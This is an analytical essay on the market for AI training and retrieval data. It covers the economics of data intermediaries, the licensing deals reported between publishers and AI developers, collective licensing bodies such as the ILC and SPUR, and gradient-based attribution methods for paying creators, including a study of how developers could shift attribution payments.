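Bergemann and colleagues add a middleman. An intermediary buys data about what consumers would pay for a product and sells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary also passes the pooled data back to consumers, who can then judge better what the product is worth to them. Let *G* be the percentage of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that everyone's data explains, and *G*₋ the percentage that the others' data explains without hers. For each consumer,

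producer pays = *G* / 4

consumer must receive = 3/8 × (*G* − *G*₋)

The intermediary therefore breaks even when *G*₋ is a third of *G*. If everyone's data explains 60% of the variation, the sums look like this, in arbitrary units:

| Explained without her data | Producer pays | She must receive | Intermediary's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 20% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 0% | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 |

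The last row describes data that is worth most when combined. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients who need a therapy to different degrees but share a mistaken idea of its risks. Pooling their data would expose the mistake, and every patient would gain if the mistake is large. But a patient who refuses to sell still learns about the mistake from everyone else's data, and the producer can't work out how much to charge her. Each patient therefore wants more for taking part than the producer will pay, and nobody sells. Such a market supplies overlapping data cheaply but may not supply complementary data at all.

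The intermediary earns even more if it removes names and sells only information about the market as a whole. Any positive correlation then makes the business profitable once there are enough consumers. As their number grows, the payment to each consumer falls towards zero and total payments stay below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. A large dataset can even cost less in total than a small one.

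These low payments depend on each consumer expecting the others to sell. If the intermediary can't count on that, it can approach consumers one at a time, compensating the first for her full loss and later ones for less. The upper limit on total payments then rises with the logarithm of the number of consumers, so increasing the number from a thousand to a million less than doubles it.

If the intermediary sells data with names attached, it still pays consumers, because each consumer knows something about herself that nobody else's data reveals. Training data seems to divide in a similar way, because most novels have many substitutes and the only report on a drug trial has none. But both papers are theoretical, and neither measures actual payments.

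### Other reasons prices stay low

Sellers also compete with free data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mention Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, as substitutes that limit what a commercial supplier can charge. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports a similar argument from the media writer Brian Morrissey, who thinks most published content isn't distinctive enough to command a price. For example, a developer whose chatbot already has one good enchilada recipe doesn't need to buy a better one.

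Legal uncertainty reduces what a developer will pay for permission. A developer that sees a 20% chance of eventually owing $3,000 for a book it used without asking would value the legal protection in a licence at about $600. Pachal blames this uncertainty for the slow growth of the training market, since few companies want to build a payment system for something a court may soon declare free. The US Department of Justice has encouraged developers to wait by telling the court in the *New York Times* case that training is fair use. Buyers also can't tell from inspecting the files whether the seller was entitled to license them.

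Sellers also far outnumber buyers. Thousands of publishers and websites would like to sell to the handful of companies that train leading models. A developer can try another magazine if talks with one fail, but a magazine that can't reach a deal with OpenAI has perhaps five or six comparable customers left. Individual creators usually can't get a meeting because they have too little to sell to meet a developer's minimum deal size.

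A model also keeps what it learned after a licence ends, which weakens the seller when the contract comes up for renewal. The developer would need new permission to train a successor on the same text, but the seller can't take anything away from the existing model. The Associated Press, the American news agency, signed a two-year agreement in 2023 that let OpenAI train on its stories. In May 2026 it sold OpenAI its vote counts through the 2028 elections, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press* (2026). The new deal doesn't prove that OpenAI had lost interest in the old stories, but no earlier licence could have given it the results of elections that hadn't happened.

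Developers can sometimes bypass publishers by buying from companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which scrape the web in bulk and resell the content. Pachal cites an estimate that this business is worth about $1 billion, very little of which reaches the newsrooms that did the reporting. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reported that scraping rose 185% in a year.

### Who gets the money

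Most contracts are private, so any account of this market is incomplete. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled 78 deals from 2020 to 2025, using announcements, company filings and press reports, and published the terms of 24 major ones. They report that only 7 of the 24 include payment to the people who made the data. Both work for Open Data Labs, which is in the data business, so they have an interest in how people see this market.

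Their claim that the other 17 deals reward only intermediaries is overstated. Their own table marks eight deals as paying creators (one is Anthropic's court settlement with authors), nine as not paying them, and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. Two of the 24 are purchases of a company or a large stake in one. Among the nine that don't pay creators, News Corp's journalists get no share of its income from OpenAI but are paid salaries for writing the articles, while Reddit's users get neither.

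These are some of the terms the survey reports:

| Data | Seller and buyer | Reported price | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books | HarperCollins to Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Half |
| Unpublished videos | Video makers to OpenAI and Meta | $1 to $4 a minute | Paid directly |
| Music | Independent labels to European start-ups | €0.30 to €2 a track | Yes, amount unknown |
| Stock images | Freepik to unnamed developers | 2 to 4 cents an image | None |
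| Social media posts | Reddit to Google | About $60 million a year | None |
| News archive | News Corp to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | None |
| News and recipes | *New York Times* to Amazon | $20–25 million a year | None |
| Magazines | Dotdash Meredith to OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | None |
| Scientific publications | Wiley to Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | $23 million | None |
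| News | *Le Monde* to OpenAI and Perplexity | Undisclosed | 25% to journalists |

At three cents each, about 170,000 images cost as much as one HarperCollins book. The difference is too large for length or labour to explain. Freepik sold about 200 million images, many of which could presumably replace one another, while Microsoft was buying individually chosen titles, each with a named author.

Creators mostly get a share when a contract sets a price per unit with an obvious creator, such as a book, a song or a minute of video, but mostly get nothing from a flat fee for an archive or a feed. Part of the reason is that splitting a flat fee can be impractical. If 100 million people had written the posts that Google pays for, equal shares would be 60 cents a year each, and sending the payments might use up much of the money. *Le Monde* is an exception because a union bargained for its journalists.

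The licences that pay creators also tend to be small, for example $10 million for SourceAudio's songs and about $5 million for the unpublished videos. The main exception is commissioned work, such as the examples that Mercor's specialists write.

### Paying for training and paying for answers

Publishers have signed many more contracts in 2026. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products, about the same as News Corp's average annual income from OpenAI. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* dropped its lawsuit against OpenAI and signed an agreement with the company. The newest large deal is a multi-year licence between Meta and the magazine publisher Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

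Anthropic had been the most prominent holdout. In August, media executives said it considered its use of publishers' content fair use and had no plans to license any, but it signed a deal with the AP shortly before the US elections on 3 November. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) cites an *Adweek* report, based on two unnamed sources, that the contract let Claude show the AP's polling data on election night. Neither side has disclosed its price or length, and nothing in the *Adweek* report suggests that Anthropic may train on the AP's archive.

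The deal doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has changed its mind about fair use, because the company was paying for live retrieval, in which a chatbot looks something up while answering a question and adds what it finds to the text it is working from. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the developer needs access again whenever the facts change. On 3 November, for example, Claude needed live access to report what pollsters had found that week. Training on an archive makes a lasting difference to the model, and the developer may need the archive only once per model.

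Payment is also easier to tie to live use, because a developer can count how often its chatbot consults a source. Amazon pays Reach, publisher of the *Mirror* and the *Express* in Britain, according to how much the Nova model and the Alexa assistant use its content. Microsoft runs a pay-per-use marketplace whose sellers include the AP and USA Today Co., according to Digiday. Google has been expanding a scheme that it says pays for the value of content, though *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports scepticism from critics. Yahoo has joined a collective licence with similar aims.

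Legal risk gives developers another reason to pay for content used in answers before they pay for content used in training. The Department of Justice called training fair use, but conceded in the same statement that an output that reconstructs and distributes a copyrighted work may not be transformative. Summarising a recent article in a chatbot's answer is closer to reconstructing and distributing a work than using old articles to teach a model English.

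### Is training disappearing from contracts?

Rob Kelly, a former magazine licensing executive, has logged 99 AI licensing deals. According to his figures, reported in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals.

These figures measure different things. Suppose every contract in both years allowed training and live use, and in the later year half were mainly about live use. Kelly's first measure would give 100% and his second 50%, although no publisher had stopped selling training rights. Showing a decline would require counting the contracts that allow training in each year.

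But other evidence suggests that developers still want to license or buy training data. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) reports that Google asked publishers in June for wider permissions, including the right to train its models. Kelly himself doesn't think training deals are finished, since people keep recording more of the world. A list of publishers' licences also leaves out much of what developers now spend on training data, including payments for Mercor's experts and for the millions of print books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

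Live use has clearly grown, and the AP's two contracts with OpenAI show one seller moving from training to live data. Whether publishers have stopped selling training rights is much less clear. Counts of contracts also don't show how much money goes to each use, because a $50 million agreement and a $50,000 one each count once.

### Do licences favour large developers?

An exclusive licence keeps rivals away from the data, so it ought to cost more than an ordinary one. Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, model a market in which each purchase can harm the buyer's competitors. Suppose each of 11 developers can buy either a dataset that earns it $100 million but costs each of its ten rivals $10 million in lost business, or one that earns it $99 million and harms nobody. Each developer does better with the first dataset whatever the others do, so all of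 them buy it and end up with nothing, when each could have had $99 million if they had all bought the second.

In this example, any developer can buy data, and each is harmed when its rivals do. A developer with the only licence would gain at its rivals' expense without being harmed in return, so it might pay a premium for exclusivity. Hossain and Chen assume that sellers can't refuse a customer, so their model doesn't show how often developers would pay that premium.

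Exclusive data licences seem rare. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark three of their 24 deals as exclusive, but two of those are Meta's purchase of its stake in Scale AI and Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica. The third is News Corp's contract with OpenAI, which they cite as evidence that exclusivity raises the price. News Corp has since sold its content to Meta as well, so either the contract never excluded other AI companies or its exclusivity was limited. The three deals are therefore weak evidence that buyers pay more for exclusivity.

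The cost of licences is probably a bigger obstacle for small developers. Meta thought OpenAI was spending at least $230 million a year on them, which comes to 46 cents per user if OpenAI has 500 million users. A start-up with a million users would have to spend $230 per user each year on the same collection. If courts required licences for all training, the expense might drive some smaller competitors out of business while large companies survived.

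Several things make the price of data less of a barrier to new AI developers. Data is nonrival, so a publisher that has sold its files to OpenAI can sell the same files to a start-up for much less and still make money. Free collections such as Common Crawl remain available unless courts decide otherwise. Charging by use also helps newcomers, because they pay little until they have many users. The move from flat fees to usage fees may therefore do more for competition than a ban on exclusive contracts.

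Payment in kind could put new AI developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that a publisher that builds products with such credits finds it hard to switch to another developer. That is plausible, but they don't show that any publisher has stayed with a developer for this reason.

### Will people still produce the data?

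Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that low prices lead to too much data, while publishers warn that low prices will lead to too little. Both can be right, because people produce location data whatever its price, but a newspaper investigation costs money that the publisher has to recover.

The direct evidence on publishers is about visits to their sites. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the *New York Times* case that chatbot use has replaced visits to the original sources, which fits Microsoft's click figures. Publishers lose advertising and subscription income when visits fall, but the evidence doesn't show how many articles went unwritten as a result. A researcher could measure that by comparing the output of publishers whose readers can get the same information from a chatbot with that of publishers whose readers can't, while allowing for the other reasons newsrooms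 have been shrinking.

Licence fees replace some of the lost income for a few companies. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, News Corp had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million. Its agreements with OpenAI and Meta are together worth up to about $25 million a quarter, or about 1% of that revenue. Kelly points out that such fees are almost pure profit, so they could account for roughly a tenth of the net income. News Corp decides whether to spend any of the money on more reporting.

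Most publishers have no such income. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, told AdNews (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026) that publishers are treating deals like News Corp's as normal when they are outliers. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position. Large ones have lawyers, and small ones mostly want chatbots to help people discover them.

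The effect on supply will probably depend heavily on who pays for the work now. Reddit's users write for nothing, and university researchers live on salaries and grants, so neither group depends on licence fees. A local newspaper that depends on advertising is much more exposed, and it may be the only source for what happened at a council meeting. Developers can commission some of what they lack, as Mercor's customers do. But that money goes to specialists who write examples for a model, and the developers usually keep the results to themselves, so neither readers nor other developers can use them.

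## Could data holders be paid according to what they contribute?

Negotiated prices are a poor guide to how much a seller's data improved a model. There are three main designs for a more systematic payment rule.

| Design | Who measures | What the money pays for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per work | Nobody, beyond counting titles | Permission to use the work | Useful and useless works earn the same |
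| Pooled fee | A collecting society, using reports of use | Access to every member's work | Uses that nobody can count earn nothing |
| Payment by influence | An independent auditor with the model and its training data | Estimated effect of each training example on each output | The estimates are noisy, and the developer can shift them |

### A fee for each work

A flat fee is the cheapest payment scheme to run. Microsoft's deal for HarperCollins books used one, at $5,000 a title, and so did Anthropic's court settlement, at about $3,100 a title (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). Some authors thought the settlement was small compensation for a continuing threat to their work.

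A developer can't reduce a flat fee per book by adjusting its model. But a writer who publishes one long saga as three books collects three fees, and writers don't earn more if the model is very successful.

Lump-sum payments for data are common. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, compiled 73 public data deals and found only six that share revenue with the people who made the data. Their conclusion that creators' royalties round to zero goes a little far, because only one of the six has a public figure ($2,500) and the total is unknown. They also point out that a creator paid a lump sum has no financial reason to maintain the data or watch for misuse.

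### A shared pool

Collecting societies have divided music royalties for decades. *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025), from the American publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, explains that rights holders assign their rights to the society. The society sells licences in its own name and divides the income, often according to actual use, to the extent that it can afford to track that use.

A pool can reach people who could never negotiate alone, but it rarely pays them much. Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) paid £12.4 million to 31,569 members in one round, mostly from licences for copying in schools, businesses and elsewhere (ALCS, *September 2026 distribution*, 2026). The average was £393, but 61% of members received between £10 and £100, and 0.4% received more than £10,000.

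The first large attempt to pay data holders this way for AI use across the web is the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit that more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched on 12 November 2026. It grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets a website state its licence terms in a form that crawlers can read. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ILC's first commercial customer is Yahoo, for an AI tool called Scout that answers users' questions.

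Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collective. The fee rises with revenue, but the ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds wouldn't tell Guaglione (2026) the amount for *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Each publisher's share depends on how much of its content Scout uses and whether Scout credits it. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab item with the same title, quotes an example in which a publisher whose article was used only to check a fact gets less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results shown under its name.

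These rules pay only when an AI answer looks up a work, so they give nothing to a novelist whose book was used only to train a model to follow a long story. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, argues that AI developers should also pay for the library behind the answers. The ILC could license training too, but it would need another way to divide the money, such as by word count.

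A pool may also fail to pay the people who created the work. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes research on licensing under the EU's text and data mining rules, where the fees go to rights holders, who are often publishers or record labels. The Amsterdam paper also considers a levy on AI. Many European governments already impose levies on copying equipment, and ALCS's last round included £306,205 from these levies.

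### Measuring influence on each output

Data attribution means estimating which training examples influenced a given output. The Swedish music society STIM and its Canadian counterpart SOCAN have backed paying creators on this basis, as have companies that sell attribution services.

The usual methods rely on gradients. The gradient of a piece of text is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, giving how much a slight increase in that parameter would raise or lower the loss on the text. Payment then works like this:

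1. Choose a token that the model generated and calculate its gradient.
2. Calculate the gradient of every training example.
3. Score each example by multiplying the two lists parameter by parameter and adding up the products. A high score means that training on the example also makes the output more likely.
4. Rank the examples and give the top *k* (say, 1,000) equal shares of the payment for that token.
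5. Repeat for other tokens and average the results.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the output's gradient is (3, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 |

If only the top example earns money, A's author gets all of it. C pushes the parameters in the same direction as A but a tenth as hard, most likely because the model already predicts C well.

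For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes about 32 gigabytes, so storing the gradients for a million documents would take 32 petabytes. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers by taking random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves the scores. It then corrects for directions that many examples share and averages over a few trained versions of the model. Earlier methods of similar accuracy required retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times.

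TRAK still has to compute each full gradient before compressing it, but LoGra, by Sang Keun Choe and colleagues, does not. Within one layer of a model, a token's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists, one of signals going into the layer and one of error signals coming back. LoGra compresses these lists before multiplying them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it might shrink each list to 64 numbers and store 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An auditor can reuse the stored numbers for every later output.

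Both methods still require processing every training example once, which for a pretraining set takes roughly as much compute as the original training run. An auditor could feasibly score only the licensed works, but would have to repeat the scoring for each new model.

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the problem "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial developers don't disclose their training data. They suggest that a blanket licence may meet some creators' financial needs without detailed attribution. But a blogger who wants a reputation as an expert needs readers to see who wrote the material, and a payment from a pooled fund can't provide that.

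### How a developer could pay authors less

Even an honest auditor may not be enough. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 11 million parameters on 20 out-of-copyright books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Jane Eyre*. They treated 15 books as requiring payment to their authors and five as free to the developer, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. For each output they examined, they divided the money among the 1,000 top-ranked examples, and the developer kept any share that went to free books.

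The researchers then gave the trained model more practice on the paid books through fine-tuning, and made it worse at the free ones through unlearning, which runs training in reverse. The developer in this set-up couldn't see or query the attribution method, and the auditor had the real training data and model.

| Model | Correct next characters, paid books | Output matched to the right book | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) |
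|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| With mild unlearning | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| With strong unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

Strong unlearning cut the authors' share by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The worst-hit author's payment fell from 13 cents to one cent under TRAK. In a separate demonstration, a model trained on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet* still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, while George Lucas's payment fell from 45 cents to 10.

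This happens for the same reason that example C ranked behind example A. An example's push on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Raising *p* from 50% to 90% cuts the push from 0.5 to 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore shrinks the gradients of the paid books, and unlearning enlarges those of the free books, which then fill more of the top 1,000 places. As a result, authors earn less when the model has learned their work better.

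Keating and colleagues say that the developer gets more from the authors' books while paying less for them, but their evidence that it gets more is mixed. The model became much worse at predicting unseen passages from those books, and they suspect overfitting. Their evidence that it kept the authors' style comes from having GPT-4o read each output and pick the most similar book from a list of the 20 titles. An overfitted model that keeps mentioning Sherlock Holmes would do well on that test without writing any better.

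### Would it work on a large model?

The arithmetic is the same at any size. According to Keating and colleagues, LoGra's developers had already noticed that a few examples with very large gradients could dominate the results, especially in language models. AI developers also routinely fine-tune models on good books, so they could underpay authors in this way without meaning to.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to commercial models. The largest savings came with a drop in accuracy that no commercial developer would accept. Free text also makes up most of what a large model learns from, and unlearning all of it would ruin the product. A developer might do better by unlearning a small set of free books that resemble the paid ones, though Keating and colleagues didn't test this. They call such operations easy to justify on technical grounds, which is true of fine-tuning, but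 a company would have trouble explaining why it made its model worse at handling Jane Austen's novels. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

Some payment rules should resist this kind of manipulation better. The most promising rule fixes the total payment before anyone measures contributions. Suppose a developer owes authors 5% of its revenue, and the auditor ranks only the paid works to divide the money. Shifting credit to free books then saves the developer nothing. The developer could still favour one author over another, but it would have much less reason to. Ranking only the paid works also takes less work. The drawback is that attribution no longer helps to set the total.

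An auditor could also divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Examples A and C would then tie. This should remove the simplest form of the problem, although the direction of a very small gradient may be mostly noise. The choice of method seems to matter a lot, since LoGra's losses were much smaller. Alternatively, an auditor could score the model as it was before post-training, but the developer could respond by changing the pretraining mixture, and the scores would apply to a model that nobody uses.

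Data holders can cheat too, by manipulating the scores. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which the data supplier did this, for example by raising the model's loss on chosen examples. A rule that rewards large gradients gives writers a reason to submit strange text rather than useful text.

### Bargaining together

However the money is divided, the total depends on what data holders can withhold. A single archive adds almost nothing when many others resemble it, but a large group can matter a lot. Suppose a developer can train on 100 similar news archives, where the first ten add $50 million to its profits and each further ten add half as much as the ten before. Losing ten of the 100 would lower its profits by about $0.1 million, while losing 90 would lower them by about $50 million.

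| Archives withheld together | Developer's loss | Loss per archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 50 | $3.0 million | $61,000 |
| 80 | $24.9 million | $311,000 |
| 100 | $99.9 million | $999,000 |

The last column shows the most the developer would pay each member of the group. Compared with an archive acting alone, each archive can ask for nearly nine times as much if half of them act together, and over 140 times as much if all of them do.

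The largest coalition of news publishers is SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), which the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched in February 2026. More than 40 publishers, including *The New York Times*, joined in October (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*), bringing it to over 80 members in more than 20 countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*). The owner of the *Daily Mail* joined SPUR's board in November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

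The SPUR Coalition is working on common standards rather than a common price. Under its first technical standard, AI companies would record when they retrieve a news article, cite it or use it as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). These records would help any scheme that pays by use, but keeping them would be voluntary. In November 2025, AI companies weren't yet complying with a separate standard, RSL, Digiday reported.

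A data union would bargain for people who may own no copyright in what they supply, such as drivers, patients or website users. Its main advantage might be the power to refuse. In the example of Ann and Beth, a platform bought both women's data for $47.50, although they valued the privacy they lost at $250. A union that sold both women's data or neither would have asked for at least $250. The data was worth only $200 to the platform, so there would have been no sale, and both women would have been better off. But Ann would have to be bound by the union's decision, because if she sold alone, the platform would learn most of what it wanted to know about Beth.

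Jia and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which a marketplace would use small test models to find the combination of sources that most improves performance on a particular task. The holders of those sources would form a union for that task and divide the proceeds. This arrangement could suit complementary data, which is worth most when sold together.

### Obstacles to higher prices

Joint withholding fails if developers can get the same material elsewhere. Companies can use free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel to get publishers' content far faster than they could negotiate a licence, according to *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Withholding also doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

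Members also have a reason to leave the group and sell on their own. If 80 of the 100 archives refuse to sell, one that leaves can ask for up to $1.7 million, more than five times the $311,000 that each could hope for by staying. Publishers already sell separately, including SPUR members such as *The New York Times* and the Associated Press. Davies reported Condé Nast's contract with Meta within weeks of the ILC's launch.

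The ILC doesn't try to prevent this. Joining is free, and members choose which licences to accept and keep any contracts of their own (久遠, 2026, *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*). Those terms make it easy for the ILC to recruit 3,000 members but hard for it to withhold their work. The ILC is useful to Yahoo, but so far it lacks the "single, indispensable offering" that the American music societies ASCAP and BMI create by pooling rights, although it compared itself to them when it was called the RSL Collective.

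The loose terms may help with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on prices. American music licensing has operated under a settlement with the Justice Department since 1941 (Techdirt, *DOJ Makes Smart Decision On Music Licensing*, 2016). In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the societies' blanket licences were not automatically illegal, partly because no single composer could sell access to a whole catalogue and partly because composers could still sell their own work individually. A data coalition that stopped its members from selling individually would have more bargaining power but a weaker legal defence.

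Supporters of collective licensing nevertheless expect very large sums. An RSL executive spoke of a $100 billion opportunity (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). Guaglione reports that Mather Economics, a firm that advises publishers, estimates that collective licences could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, many times the $230 million that Meta thought OpenAI was spending on licences. The estimate draws on scaling laws, which describe what all the text together contributes, so publishers could collect that much only if almost all of them withheld their work and developers had no substitutes.

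A fee that rises with revenue is easier on small developers than a fixed price. At 15%, a start-up with $2 million in revenue would owe $300,000, and Leeds says this lets new companies enter the market. But in 2025 he also expected minimum payments, which would be hardest on the smallest companies. Payment by influence would be harder still for them, because each new model would need a costly audit. These schemes would also be difficult for developers that release their models for anyone to download, since they can't see what other people's copies produce and may earn nothing from them.
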